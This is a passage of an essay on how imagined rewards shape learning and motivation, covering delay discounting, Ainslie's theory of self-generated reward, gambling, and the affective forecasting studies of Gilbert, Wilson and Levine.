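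The rats may instead have linked the events afterwards. Tasting the sucrose might remind them of the tone, and the tone might remind them of being ill. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* discusses a similar choice of explanations for preconditioned cues, such as cue A, which rats met with B before B led to sugar. Rats come to expect sugar after A. They may work this out step by step when they meet A, or B may have reminded them of A just before the sugar arrived, so that A became associated with sugar directly. The earlier finding that A did not reinforce lever pressing favours the step-by-step explanation, because a direct association should give A some value. So mediated learning probably doesn't happen every time a cue could call something to mind.

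It may also happen mainly early in training. According to *Training-Dependent Change in Content of Association in Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning*, the amount of training may determine whether a cue calls up the look and taste of a specific food or only its general appeal. The mouse experiment in *Impaired Reality Testing* fits this. After a little training that paired a smell with sugar, normal mice formed an aversion to sugar when the smell was followed by illness. After more training, normal mice no longer did this, but mice lacking a particular enzyme still did. The normal mice may have learned to distinguish the thought of sugar from actual sugar.

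Holland's rats are only partly comparable to Dabas's participants, because the food was absent but the illness was real. His experiment shows that an absent food can lose value, but not that an animal can reward itself by thinking of food.

### Imagining the future and waiting for it

Imagination also affects choices between rewards now and rewards later. Psychologists often describe how people discount a delayed reward with the formula

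value now = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Take a choice between €5 now and €10 in 60 days. If k is 0.02 per day, the €10 is worth €4.55 and the person takes the €5. If k falls to 0.015, it is worth €5.26 and the person waits.

Imagining specific events in one's own future, known as episodic future thinking, makes people more willing to wait. In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 48 articles, with a total of 3,882 participants. On average, people who had imagined future events were 0.44 standard deviations more patient than people who had done something else, which means about two-thirds of them were more patient than the average person in the comparison group. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* found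 a similar average, 0.52, from 47 studies.

The effect does not seem to depend on selective publication or on participants' wish to please. Rösch and colleagues found no significant difference between published and unpublished results, and the effect was largest in studies whose purpose was hardest to guess. In a replication attempt, *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, imagining future events affected patience, but reminders of death and poverty, which had also been thought to affect it, made no difference.

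The explanation closest to the idea of imagined reward is that people enjoy some of the later reward in advance and so value it more. Several results support this. In the analysis by Rösch and colleagues, imagining positive events clearly increased patience (effect size 0.52), while the effects of imagining neutral and negative events were not statistically significant. More vivid imagining went with more patience. Imagining the delayed reward itself, such as what the money would buy, had a larger effect (0.71) than imagining other future events (0.39). People with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes have great difficulty imagining future scenes. They discount delayed rewards about as steeply as other people, but encouraging them to imagine the future did not make them more patient.

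In *Enhanced Neural Responses to Imagined Primary Rewards Predict Reduced Monetary Temporal Discounting*, Hakimi and Hare (2015) scanned participants while they imagined receiving a primary reward, and had them make choices about delayed money in a separate task. Participants whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the imagined reward were more patient, discounting the delayed money less. This activity predicted discounting with 62% accuracy between people and 73% within the same person, compared with 50% by chance. The result is a correlation, so these participants might have been patient for some other reason.

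The 0.39 for unrelated events is hard to explain as a taste of the reward in advance. Imagining a friend's wedding shouldn't make €10 in two months any more enjoyable, yet it makes people more willing to wait for the money. In a doctoral thesis, Kinley (2024) argues from several experiments that simulating the future reward may not be the best explanation. Perhaps imagining a pleasant event makes the future in general seem closer or more worth having. Pleasant thoughts about the past are much less effective. In one experiment in *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), recalling past episodes reduced discounting on one measure but not another, and two further experiments gave weak or no support. The extra effect of imagining the reward itself could still come from tasting it in advance.

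These experiments show that imagination can make a distant reward more attractive at the moment of choice. That is enough to explain why someone buys one lottery ticket, but not why they keep buying tickets for 22 years. Participants only decided whether to wait for a reward on offer. They did not have to carry on after a promised reward repeatedly failed to arrive, as a lottery player does after losing 50 times in a row.

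### When imagining reduces effort or appetite

Imagining success can also make people do less to achieve it. In 2011 the psychologists Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen reported four experiments on the effects of imagining an ideal future. In one, women who imagined looking glamorous in high-heeled shoes had lower systolic blood pressure than women who questioned the fantasy. The researchers used blood pressure as a sign of energy. In another, students who imagined the coming week going perfectly felt less energetic than students who imagined it neutrally, and reported getting less done.

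Expecting success has a different effect from fantasising about it. In 2002 Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed graduates who were looking for work. Those who thought they were likely to find a good job later had more offers, while those who often enjoyed daydreams about their new job made fewer applications, had fewer offers and earned less. These were correlations, and people whose search was going badly might have daydreamed for comfort. The later experiments avoid this problem by assigning the fantasies at random.

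Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau found in 2010 that imagining eating a food can reduce appetite for it. Participants imagined 33 actions and then ate freely from a bowl of M&Ms. Some imagined putting 30 coins into a laundry machine and eating three M&Ms, and others imagined three coins and 30 M&Ms. Those who imagined eating 30 M&Ms ate fewer from the bowl. Imagining 30 M&Ms did not reduce how much cheese people ate, so participants had not simply become full or bored. In another experiment, people who had imagined eating a lot of cheese worked less to get some, but liked it as much as other people did. In 2018 a large project that repeated experiments from *Science* and *Nature* found the M&M effect again.

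The temporal-difference rule doesn't predict this, because imagining a pleasant food should raise its value or leave it unchanged. Distinguishing stored value from present appetite resolves the conflict. Morewedge's participants seem to have had enough cheese for the moment, like a rat that has just eaten, without learning that cheese was worth less. Dabas's participants were learning how much to value their acquaintances, and had no appetite for them that imagining could reduce.

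Repetition also matters. Three imagined M&Ms were too few to reduce eating, and Benoit's participants imagined each meeting only three times. Dabas's participants imagined the same people many times, but nearly always in a new scene. The loss of appetite may require imagining the same thing over and over, though food could be a special case. Researchers could test this by having people imagine one acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday 30 times in a row, and comparing this with imagining 30 different pleasant scenes.

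The different effects on patience and effort need another explanation, because a positive fantasy about next week can be almost the same thought as a positive event imagined in a discounting experiment. One likely reason is that choosing to wait for €10 takes no work, while a student who imagines a perfect week still has to do the work. If the fantasy feels like success, it may narrow the gap between where she is and where she wants to be, and on Juechems and Summerfield's account that gap is the source of her motivation. Oettingen's later research fits this explanation, since it found that people try harder when they imagine a goal and then think about what stands in the way, provided they expect to succeed.

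Buying a lottery ticket is more like choosing to wait than like a week of studying, because it takes a minute and the player can do nothing afterwards to improve his chances. So a fantasy about the jackpot could make the ticket more attractive even if it left him less inclined to earn the money at work. He might eventually tire of imagining the same yacht every evening, as Morewedge's participants tired of imagined cheese, but he might avoid this by imagining a yacht one week and a vineyard the next.

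## What keeps imagined reward from replacing real reward?

If imagined and real results affect a lottery ticket's value equally, a player who imagines nine wins, each worth 1, for every draw he loses can keep that value near 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value swings between about 0.85 and 0.94, however many draws he loses.

Here imagination keeps a useless action attractive, but it could also make action unnecessary. If hunting for a meal took an hour, and imagining a meal for a minute were as rewarding as eating one, an hour of daydreaming would be as rewarding as 60 meals. An agent that could reward itself this freely would have no reason to do anything else, and would starve. AI researchers call this wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal directly, without the outcome it is supposed to track. People daydream but still cook dinner, so something must limit imagined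 reward.

### Grounding value in survival

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd supposes that merely thinking of freedom releases dopamine in someone who values it. He credits a similar view to the neuroscientist Read Montague, who thinks that people can plug in almost anything as a source of reward. Herd saw that such a critic might reward itself for thinking, and O'Reilly's comment on the post pressed the point. (O'Reilly commented as "rcoreilly". Zotero's *Randall C. O'Reilly* page connects that handle with a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, and O'Reilly's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) adds a post at the Astera Institute in Berkeley. He is almost certainly the O'Reilly who has written several papers with Herd.)

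O'Reilly separated the question of whether a critic can learn to value a new abstract idea from the question of how it tells reality from imagination. He saw no good answer except to tie value firmly to survival. He thought any flaw in the system would quickly get out of control, as heroin use does. He was willing to count social motives as part of the foundation, but thought they could get out of control too. Members of a group, such as a cult, can reward each other's approval with more approval until they become a "mutual admiration society". He expected such groups to end when their beliefs conflicted strongly enough with survival.

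Heroin is an awkward example for the argument that primary rewards keep motivation from short-circuiting, because a drug's effect is usually counted as a primary reward and an addict's motivation fails in this way anyway. Whether the agent controls the supply of a reward matters more than whether the reward meets a bodily need. Food protects an agent from rewarding itself mainly because the agent can't produce food by thinking.

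It is also not enough for a value to have started with a primary reward, because imagined meals could still strengthen a liking for meat that began with real ones. To prevent this, the brain would have to let only primary rewards train the critic. Human brains don't seem to follow this rule, because the participants in Dabas's experiment came to like acquaintances more after imagining kindnesses from them.

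### Making imagined rewards weaker

Herd's own answer was that the critic can learn when an attractive idea won't lead to anything. He compared this to a rat that has learned to expect food after a red light, except when a blue light comes on too. Psychologists call this conditioned inhibition. (Herd called the blue light a "blocker", but "blocking" usually refers to a different effect, which may be why O'Reilly asked him to spell it out.) If the red light is worth 1 and the two lights together bring nothing, the blue light's value falls to −1, so that the sum is zero. The awareness that one is only imagining could work in the same way:

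V(freedom) + V(only imagining) = 1 − 1 = 0

Planning also requires imagination. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has to imagine living in a freer country, and on Herd's theory the critic's response to that scene makes the plan attractive. If every imagined scene carried a penalty of −1, nobody would find a plan attractive. To penalise only idle imagining, the critic would need a cue that distinguishes it from serious planning. Herd suggests that the brain may represent "planning but not doing" separately, but gives no evidence that the critic uses such a signal.

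He also suggests that imagined events produce weaker signals than real ones, which would leave reality in control. The arithmetic depends on what "weaker" means. It might mean that the critic learns less from an imagined event. If each daydream has a fraction w of the effect of a real draw, nine daydreams per draw give the ticket a value of

V = 9w / (9w + 1)

This is 0.47 when w is a tenth and 0.08 when w is a hundredth. But more daydreaming can make up for slower learning. When w is a hundredth, 900 daydreams per draw bring the value back to 0.9.

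Alternatively, the imagined win might feel less good. If it feels like 0.3 and the critic learns from it at the full rate, nine daydreams per draw give a value of 0.27, and no number of daydreams can raise the value above 0.3. This is a much better safeguard because it limits the value itself, not just how quickly it rises.

Herd doesn't say whether he means that imagined reward is smaller than real reward or that people learn from it more slowly, and he cites no experiment that measured either. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving people a symbol that never brings a real reward and varying how often they imagine that it does. If the symbol's value levels off at the same low point however often they imagine the reward, the imagined reward is smaller. If the value keeps climbing towards that of a real reward, they are only learning more slowly.

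The consequences of daydreaming may also discourage it. In Herd's example, someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry in the evening. The brain then has to work out what went wrong, as it would if the person had hunted where there was no game. Someone who loses a job after months of arguing about freedom on the internet may likewise come to value those arguments less. Herd similarly reasons that curiosity must be weaker than hunger, or animals would explore until they starved.

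This correction often comes late. If γ is 0.99 per minute, hunger six hours away counts at the start of the afternoon for less than 3% of what immediate hunger would. A person can work out the connection by reasoning, but the simple learning rule would barely capture it. Some fantasies also cost almost nothing. The Ohio man who spent $10 a month on lottery tickets probably never went hungry because of them. Consequences are much less likely to stop cheap fantasies like his than expensive ones.

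### Plans that the planner doesn't believe in

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns from reward, puts the safeguard in the world model. Suppose a man considers picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. His world model predicts whether this will work, and his critic responds to the predicted outcome. The critic needs no opinion about locks. It values the concept "me eating candy" because that concept has reliably come before primary reward, and the plan's appeal depends on how strongly the plan activates the concept:

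appeal of a plan = value of the concept × strength of activation

Suppose the concept of eating candy is worth 1. If he is nearly certain that he will be eating candy in a minute, the activation might be 0.9, so the plan's appeal is 0.9. If he thinks the lock will probably defeat him, or that opening it will take six hours, the activation might be only 0.1. He can't make the plan more attractive by deciding to believe in it, any more than he can decide to believe that he is scuba diving. The world model learns from whether its predictions come true, not from whether they are pleasant, so someone who has often heard a door handle click can't help expecting the click.

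Byrnes has also suggested that reward follows changes in how strongly a person expects something. Suppose the thought of candy raises the man's expectation from 0 to 0.3, and a definite plan raises it to 0.9. He gets rewards of 0.3 and then 0.6. If he gives up the plan, his expectation drops back to zero and he gets −0.9, so the rewards add up to zero. If he eats the candy, his expectation also drops, but the reward from eating makes up for it. A daydreamer could avoid the final −0.9 only by never ending the daydream, and even then would be rewarded just once, for starting it.

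This deals with wireheading, but it makes lottery play harder to explain. If a player enjoys his ticket before the draw, his disappointment at losing should cancel all of that enjoyment. In Loewenstein's model of anticipation, the waiting is pleasant for as long as it lasts, and losing does not cancel that pleasure. Measuring players' happiness before the draw and for several days after a loss would help to decide between the two accounts.

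Byrnes's account can explain the lottery in another way. A person discussing it with him observed that imagining something seems to have a minimum effect, however unlikely the event. Byrnes agreed that a concept must reach some threshold of activity to affect the brain at all, and thought this might be related to people's trouble with small probabilities. For example, a one in ten million chance of winning $3.5 million is worth 35 cents. But if the concept of winning can't be activated at less than one part in 100,000, the ticket will feel as if it were worth $35. It could keep feeling that way through any number of losses, even if the critic had learned nothing from daydreams.

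This account has two weak points. One is that people's wishes do affect their beliefs. Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes the idea that cash has magically appeared in his wallet. The disappointment of looking inside would make the idea less attractive next time. But he might avoid looking, or find no cash and decide he must have put it in the bank. Byrnes regards this as a common human failing that the brain has only partial defences against.

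The other is that people can enjoy imagining things they don't expect. The same discussion partner pointed out that he can imagine how good beans would taste just as easily when he knows there are none in the house. Byrnes replied that idle thoughts activate a concept weakly, expectations more strongly and direct experience most strongly, though he admitted that this was vague and that he had not justified it. Dabas's participants liked the acquaintances more afterwards, even though they did not believe the acquaintances had just wished them a happy birthday. So weak activation can still change what a person values, and the question is still how much weaker it is.

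### Spoiling a fantasy by rushing it

Ainslie (2013) argues that people produce their own reward all the time, whereas the explanations so far treat self-made reward as a malfunction to be prevented. He calls it "endogenous reward", meaning reward that a person generates mentally and that doesn't strictly depend on outside events. He thinks appetite limits it, just as someone with a full fridge can eat at any moment but can't enjoy eating all day.

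People work for goals that are decades away, even though discounting should make those goals almost worthless. By the discounting formula V = A / (1 + kD), someone with an impatience, k, of 0.02 per day values a reward of 100 in twenty years at about 0.7 today. People are far more impatient than this when their present comfort is at stake. In some experiments, students chose a short, immediate break from unpleasant noise over a much longer break that would start within about a minute. Ainslie concludes that a plan for the distant future can compete with present comforts only if thinking about it is rewarding now.

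Byrnes would explain the same behaviour by social approval. Someone saving for a car can feel proud of saving today, because their friends think well of people who save. The reward for each step is therefore immediate and comes from a built-in social motive. This plausibly explains many long projects, but it is less convincing for games that people play alone and never mention.

The formula also explains why appetite is hard to manage. If k = 1 and a person can have either 4 units now or 10 units in four steps, the options are worth 4 and 10/5 = 2, so the person takes the 4 units. Ten steps earlier, the smaller reward was worth 4/11 = 0.36 and the larger one 10/15 = 0.67, so the same person would have chosen to wait. The preference switches when the smaller reward is about 1.7 steps away.

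Economists usually assume a curve that doesn't allow this switch. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.75, the 10 units are worth 3.16 when the 4 units are available immediately. Ten steps earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor, so the 4 units are still worth more. Experiments with people and other animals have often found a curve that does allow switching, which Ainslie calls hyperbolic.

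Now suppose the 4 units are the pleasure of skipping to the end of a fantasy, and the 10 units are the pleasure of reaching the end after a long build-up. The daydreamer would prefer the build-up beforehand, but he skips to the ending once it is close. A person who snacks too much can lock the kitchen, but a daydreamer has no way to block his own access to the ending.

Ainslie (2017) illustrates the loss with a simple model. Appetite builds at a steady rate until the person starts to consume the reward, and then runs down at a steady rate. The reward from each episode is the area of a triangle, which is half its height times its duration:

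| Pattern | Height | Duration | Episodes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consuming as soon as it is tempting | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Consuming after an enforced delay | 2.25 | 4.2 | 2 | 9.45 |
| Constant nibbling | 0.225 | 0.42 | 17 | 0.8 |

The first two patterns take the same total time, but waiting produces 50% more reward. This is entirely because the model assumes that a bigger appetite takes longer to satisfy. If every episode in those two patterns lasted 2.8, both would total 6.3 and there would be no reason to wait. Ainslie chose straight lines for simplicity and says that little is known about the properties of mental appetites, so the model shows only how rushing could spoil a fantasy, without establishing that it does.

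Learning what to expect can also reduce appetite, and waiting doesn't restore it. In 1917 the psychologist Raymond Dodge noticed that popular songs and good jokes soon become tiresome, and attributed this to fatigue. Ainslie points out that fatigue goes away with rest, whereas a joke never regains the effect it had when it was new, because the listener has learned what is coming. Learning to anticipate helps a person reach a reward in the outside world faster, but it uses up a reward that exists only in the mind. The experiment in which imagining M&Ms reduced people's appetite for real ones is some evidence that imagination alone can use up an appetite, though it measured desire for food, not desire to go on imagining.

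### Solitaire, fiction and sport

If imagined rewards lose their appeal when people take them at will, people should get more from these rewards by tying them to events they can't produce at will. Ainslie calls these events occasions. A good occasion is rare enough to stand out and hard to predict.

Solitaire is his simplest example because winning leads to nothing else. A player could win every game by moving one card illegally, but soon finds that cheating makes the game dull. Keeping to the rules makes the reward depend on the cards. Interest in the cards has to grow gradually. If a billionaire offered someone a million dollars to find the next card extremely important, the person couldn't do it. Yet players often come to care about the cards. Their interest fades if they play many games in a row, and puzzles that once excited them become too easy.

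Byrnes similarly argues that if he announced a goal of maximising the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons, he would feel no desire to pursue it, because it has no connection to his primary rewards. Ainslie would agree that an announcement isn't enough. But on his theory, a bored commuter could start guessing whether the next shirt would have an odd number of buttons, keep score, and after a few months care about the result. Byrnes could reply that surprise or mastery is a built-in reward. They would then disagree about whether the game satisfies a fixed taste or the commuter has made something rewarding that was not rewarding before.

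Fiction limits the reader in a similar way. The author decides what happens, and a reader who skips to the last page spoils the suspense. Telling oneself that a frightening film is "only a story" brings immediate relief but makes the rest of the film less exciting. John Fowles's novel *The French Lieutenant's Woman* offers more than one ending, and Ainslie thinks this produces the same uneasy feeling as the temptation to cheat at solitaire. Sport has an advantage over fiction because nobody has written the ending. Supporters can be overjoyed or miserable about a result that has no other effect on their lives, and the joy is possible partly because of the misery.

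Ainslie's most extreme case comes from Robert Coover's novel *The Universal Baseball Association*, in which a lonely accountant called J. Henry Waugh runs an imaginary baseball league with dice. When a rare throw kills his favourite player, Waugh can accept the death and grieve, or ignore the dice and ruin the game. The story illustrates the theory well, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence. Ainslie suggests Christian hermits as real people who relied mainly on imagined reward, though they presumably expected a reward from God.

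### Gambling for the suspense

Ainslie thinks the money in gambling is often a MacGuffin, even though most people who buy lottery tickets would say they are hoping to win it. MacGuffin is Alfred Hitchcock's word for the object that everyone in a film is chasing. In *Notorious* it is uranium. Diamonds would have done just as well, but without some object to chase there would be no suspense.

On this view, losses are part of what the gambler is paying for, because winning every time would be as dull as cheating at solitaire. The money also keeps the gambler from treating the game as a fantasy. Playing for tokens at a church casino night doesn't have the same effect, and rich gamblers have to risk large sums to feel any suspense. But a gambler who admitted to playing for suspense would find it hard to keep taking the money seriously, so he has a motive not to notice why he plays.

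The usual alternative explanation is that gamblers misunderstand the odds. They may think a win is due after a run of losses, or that a lucky streak will continue. In a 2008 study by Blaszczynski and colleagues, problem gamblers overwhelmingly said they raised their bets to win more or to change their luck, not for excitement. Ainslie replies that smokers rarely mention nicotine when they explain why they smoke. He also asks why someone who really wanted money would never do the simple arithmetic, or listen to people who had. He notes that publishing a lottery's odds doesn't seem to put people off.

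This reply has some force, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Gamblers who say they play for excitement confirm it, and those who deny playing for excitement have, according to the theory, a motive to deny it. Their behaviour is better evidence than what they say. Successful racetrack gamblers bet on only a few races, and professional poker players bet on only a few hands. Someone who knows this and still bets on every race probably wants something besides money, though he might just be overconfident about picking winners.

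Hyperbolic discounting might also explain gambling without invoking endogenous reward. The psychologist Howard Rachlin proposed in 1990 that gamblers add up their results only when they win. If a gambler bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, a run that ends with a win on the first bet is worth +$1, one that ends on the second is worth 0, one that ends on the third is worth −$1, and so on. These average out to zero. But the runs that lose money take longer, so the gambler discounts them more. With k = 1 and one step of delay per bet, the average becomes about +16 cents, and a fair bet looks like a good one. The same reasoning could make a slightly unfair bet attractive. This explanation fits a coin or a slot machine better than a jackpot, which most players never win, though a small prize might be enough to end a run.

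Ainslie's theory explains why a lottery player buys a ticket, which the idea that daydreams simply train the critic does not. If imagined wins were enough, he could imagine them for free. In Ainslie's theory, the ticket makes one fantasy stand out from the others he might have, and the draw determines when it ends. This only requires that the jackpot be possible, even if he never wins it. Byrnes's account also explains why he needs a ticket, since without one he has not even a faint expectation of winning.

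### How to test Ainslie's theory

Ainslie relies mostly on everyday examples, and the experiments he cites have other explanations. *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit* (Ainslie, 2017) describes one by Wittmann and colleagues in which people chose between sums of 1 to 24 cents after delays of 2 to 64 seconds. The value of a sum fell with the delay, although nobody received any money until the end of the experiment. Wittmann's team compared the announcements of money to points in a video game. Ainslie takes this as a sign that the announcements were rewarding in themselves. But news of money has come before money throughout these people's lives, so an announcement could be an ordinary learned reward. That would also explain the effect of delay, because the temporal-difference rule gives a learned reward less value when it comes later.

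In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues let students either hand in some paperwork nearby and then wait, or walk for 15 minutes to hand it in elsewhere. They got a chocolate either way. When the two places offered different but equally popular kinds of chocolate, most students walked, whichever kind was at the distant place. When both places offered the same kind, most stayed. Those who walked reported feeling happier afterwards than those who stayed. This supports Ainslie's claim that people look for a pretext to do something they will enjoy. It doesn't show that the pretext made the walk rewarding, because walking may just be more pleasant than waiting.

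Ainslie knows of no controlled research on whether people pay more for an outcome than it is objectively worth because they enjoy pursuing it. He also thinks an experiment probably can't separate the growing importance of a game from the self-imposed rules that protect it, though a mathematical model might represent both.

Simpler parts of the theory look testable. Researchers could give people a solitaire program and let a randomly chosen half turn over any card they liked. These players would win more often. If wins are ordinary rewards, they should play for longer, but if Ainslie is right, they should lose interest sooner. Even if they did lose interest sooner, the reason could be that players want to make progress by their own skill, and being able to turn over any card takes this away.

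An experiment on daydreams would test the central claim more directly. Each participant would choose a favourite fantasy. One group could indulge in it whenever they liked, and a second only on days when they rolled a six. If Ainslie's theory is right, after a couple of months the second group would still enjoy their fantasies, while the first group's would have gone stale. To check whether the breaks alone explained the difference, a third group could have the fantasy every sixth day. They would daydream as often as the dice group on average but always know when the next one was coming, so any extra enjoyment in the dice group would have to come from the surprise.

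## How well do people predict what they will feel?

A promised reward can also disappoint when it arrives. Someone who daydreams about a jackpot is partly predicting how winning would feel, and he could be wrong about that even if he won. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. They have found that people often overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect them, a tendency called the impact bias.

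According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They make mistakes about how much it will matter and for how long. The evidence for these mistakes is much better for bad events than for good ones, so it is less useful for explaining why prizes disappoint than its fame suggests.

### Comparing forecasts with feelings

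Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and rate how happy they would be some time afterwards. They then collect ratings from people who have been through the event. If forecasts for a good event average 6 on a seven-point scale and reports average 5, people have overestimated its effect by a point. Using different people for the forecasts and the reports saves years of waiting, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Following the same people avoids that problem, though researchers often lose touch with many of them.

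*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) used both designs in six studies with about a thousand participants. In the first, 532 students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted they would be at 3.89 two months after a breakup. The 36 students whose relationships had ended in the past two months rated themselves 5.42, about as happy as those who had never had a breakup. Single students were much better at predicting the effect of a relationship. They expected to be at 5.79 six months into one, and students in relationships reported 5.91 if theirs was new and 5.71 if it was older.

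Some of the error about breakups may come from a mismatch, because the forecasters could have imagined someone leaving them, whereas some of the 36 had probably done the leaving. Tenure, a permanent university post, is a cleaner case because hardly any assistant professor wants to miss it. The team wrote to assistant professors in liberal arts at the same university, and to former ones who had come up for tenure in the previous ten years. Complete answers came from 33 current assistant professors, 47 people who had got tenure and 20 who had not. Their average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

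| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | Got tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1–5 years | Missed tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6–10 years | Got tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6–10 years | Missed tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected to be 2.48 points happier over the first five years if they got tenure than if they didn't. The reported difference was 0.53 points, which was not statistically significant. But only seven people in the study had missed tenure that recently, so this result can't establish that missing tenure does no lasting harm. The forecasts for later years were about right. Recent winners were 0.66 points less happy than the forecasters expected to be if they got tenure, a difference that only just reached significance.

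The third study followed the same people over time. Voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election predicted how happy they would be a month later if their candidate won or lost. A month after George Bush won, the team reached 25 of the 57 voters by telephone. Supporters of his opponent, Ann Richards, had predicted an average happiness rating of 4.07 but reported 5.33. Bush's supporters had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that was not significant in so small a group.

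When Gilbert and colleagues combined the three studies, the overestimate for bad events was fairly large, with a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 means no effect. For good events, the correlation was between 0.02 and 0.12, which they called "truly anemic", although they had found clearer overestimates in other research. The paper mostly shows that people recover from bad news better than they expect, and it gives little reason to think that good news regularly feels less good than they expected.

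### Why forecasts go wrong

One cause of error is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting what else will be going on. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness. The fans also overestimated how much they would think about the game, and this accounted for the error. When they first wrote a detailed diary of how they would spend the following days, including classes, meals and time with friends, their forecasts became more moderate but were still too extreme.

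Focalism can affect predictions about a prize as easily as predictions about a loss. A lottery player who imagines being rich probably pictures a yacht and leaves out dental appointments, traffic and arguments with his brother, which will still affect how he feels on an ordinary day.

People may also imagine the wrong version of an event, since the one that comes to mind needn't be the likely one. In Gilbert and colleagues' example, "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly through a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. In 2005 Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson asked train passengers to remember a time they had missed a train. Passengers who could choose any occasion recalled experiences about as bad as those of passengers who had to recall their worst. If people recall an extreme case of something as familiar as missing a train, they have even less to base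 a realistic forecast on when they imagine winning a jackpot, which hardly anyone has done.

Gilbert and colleagues were most interested in a third cause, which they called immune neglect. People are good at explaining away bad news, for example by deciding that the judge was biased or that they never wanted the job. Gilbert and colleagues compare this ability to an immune system and argue that people overlook it when they predict how they will feel.

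Their last experiment tested this with 91 women students who hoped to earn $25 for trying out products. Half believed that one business student would decide alone, using questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that a panel of three would ask relevant questions and reject them only if all three independently found them unfit. Everyone then got a rejection letter. Some of the women had first predicted how they would feel if rejected. They expected their ratings to drop by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later, regardless of who made the decision.

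Immediately after the rejection letter, these women's happiness had fallen by only 0.68 points if the panel had rejected them and 0.40 points if the single student had. Ten minutes later, those rejected by the panel were 1.26 points below where they had started, while those rejected by the student were back to normal. The women had apparently not foreseen how much it would help to be able to dismiss the student as a foolish judge.

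The overestimate was clear in this experiment, but the evidence for its cause was weaker. The test of whether the women had misjudged the effect of the two procedures differently over time was not significant, and Gilbert and colleagues relied on planned comparisons between particular groups. The same was true of an experiment in which women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. Forecasters expected the story to upset them equally whether or not the parents and babysitter were to blame. Readers were less upset when someone was to blame, but the difference was borderline significant and came from only 29 readers.

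Immune neglect also can't explain why a prize disappoints, because people have no reason to explain away good news. A prize could still disappoint because of focalism, or because the winner imagined the wrong version of it or got used to it sooner than expected. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people may also exaggerate future happiness because the forecast itself feels good. A bride-to-be may expect endless bliss partly because the thought makes her happy now.

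### Are people answering a different question?

Levine and colleagues argue that the usual procedure exaggerates the bias. A researcher asks someone to imagine an election result and then asks, "In general, how happy will you feel?" The person has just pictured the result, so they may take this to mean how happy they will feel about it. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. Someone who does read the first question that way is answering a different question each time, so their answers will differ even if both are correct.

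In one study, students predicted their reaction to Barack Obama's victory in 2008, and the analysis covered the 394 who clearly preferred him or John McCain. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and others how happy they would feel about the result. The choice of question made no difference to the forecasts, which were about 7.5 out of 9 for Obama's supporters and about 3 for McCain's.

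The students' apparent accuracy depended heavily on which question they were asked after the election. When Levine and colleagues asked how happy they were in general, both groups had predicted stronger feelings than they reported. When asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had been accurate and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between forecast and report was 0.30 for general happiness and 0.89 for happiness about the result. The second figure overstates how well the students predicted their feelings, because it pools supporters of both candidates. Anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have predicted much of that student's feeling about the result.

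In another experiment, researchers asked 99 students how happy they would feel "in general" after an election. About three-quarters said they took this to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind.

The study of exam grades is more useful here because some students got a pleasant surprise. Students predicted how happy they would feel in general during the week after getting a lower grade than expected, the expected grade or a higher one. Levine and colleagues first asked half of them how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These questions made it clear that feeling happy "in general" was different from feeling happy about the grade.

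Most students did worse than they had expected. Without the extra questions, those students predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 but reported 6.36, an error of 1.94. With the extra questions, the error fell to 0.63. Clearing up the misunderstanding removed about two-thirds of the bias, but the rest was still statistically significant.

Among students who had not seen the extra questions, the 11 who did better than they had expected predicted a general happiness of 8.27 and reported 6.55. Among those who had seen the questions, the nine who did better than expected predicted 7.33 for how they would feel about the grade and reported 7.78. These groups are tiny, but a good grade may please students as much as they hoped and still do little for their general happiness.

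### The dispute over the meta-analysis

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate, in standard deviations, depended on what researchers asked after the event and when they asked it:

| Question after the event | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

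Only the 0.80 was significantly different from zero. In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that the analysis had left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. Removing those conditions raised the 0.37 to 0.53, which was significant. They also recoded several studies behind the −0.01 and got 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed ones.

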